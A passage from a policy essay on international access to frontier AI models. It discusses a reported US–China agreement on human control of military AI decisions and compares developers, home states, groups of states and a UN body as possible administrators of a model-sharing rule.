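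Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must take part in any decision to launch a major military operation, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader deal on safety, without giving its terms. In the Chinese account, which was vaguer, Xi told Trump that the two countries should keep AI under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)).

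Nobody reported an agreement on access to models. Bessent said American developers needed to keep their lead over China, and that new limits would stop Chinese customers from renting advanced chips abroad. The leading state gives up little by promising to keep humans in charge of weapons, because its generals want that control anyway, but it would lose part of its lead by sharing a frontier model. An agreement on weapons is therefore weak evidence that states would agree to share models.

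Five days later Secretary-General António Guterres asked the Council for common baselines for frontier systems, shared tests and independent oversight (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Shared tests could support a sharing rule, since governments would at least agree on which models it covered.

### Who could run the rule

An administrator must be able to stop a recipient that misuses a model, and must have some way to respond if the home state refuses to share. The four likely administrators are much better at the first than the second.

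| Administrator | If a recipient misuses the model | If the home state breaks the rule | Whose consent it can claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Can close the account at once | Must usually obey | Its owners and customers |
| Home state | Can order the account closed | Would have to restrain itself | Its own citizens |
| Group of states | Depends on the developer or home state | Members can withhold chips, sites or markets | Its members |
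| UN body | Depends on the developer or home state | Can publish the breach and press for compliance | Nearly all states |

A developer knows its customers' usage better than any government does. Anthropic extended Mythos to more than 15 countries within about two months. But a developer also has commercial reasons to prefer some customers, and few people outside the company chose it to rank nations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded much of this when he told the Security Council that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone (ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026)).

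The home state could make its promises harder to break by putting them into law. If Congress required officials to give 30 days' notice before ending an approved partner's access, except in an emergency, a president could not cut that partner off immediately. Foreign governments would still depend on Congress, as India did for its reactor fuel.

A group that includes important suppliers can respond most credibly to a broken promise. Japan and South Korea could make future supplies of chip materials and memory depend on continued access. Their reliance on American defence makes a complete boycott unlikely, but they could delay a contract or refuse a new export control that the United States wanted. However, the group has authority only over its own members, and countries outside it would have no more say than they have now.

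A UN body would have the broadest consent but the least power of its own. It could still be useful if it worked as WHO does under the influenza framework. WHO cannot order a company to hand over vaccine, but it holds contracts that companies signed because they wanted virus samples. A UN body could hold similar contracts for reserved computing capacity and distribute it to states outside the group, either giving each a minimum amount or allocating it by need. It could also publish how much capacity each developer had delivered and when. A similar record for vaccines would have shown COVAX's shortfall country by country.

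These roles could be combined, with the group bargaining with the United States for dependable access and the UN body distributing a reserved share to everyone else. Outsiders could reasonably worry that the group's members would give up the reserved share as soon as the United States offered them better terms. Outsiders would be safer if one export licence covered both the members' access and the reserved share, so that the United States could not suspend one without suspending the other.
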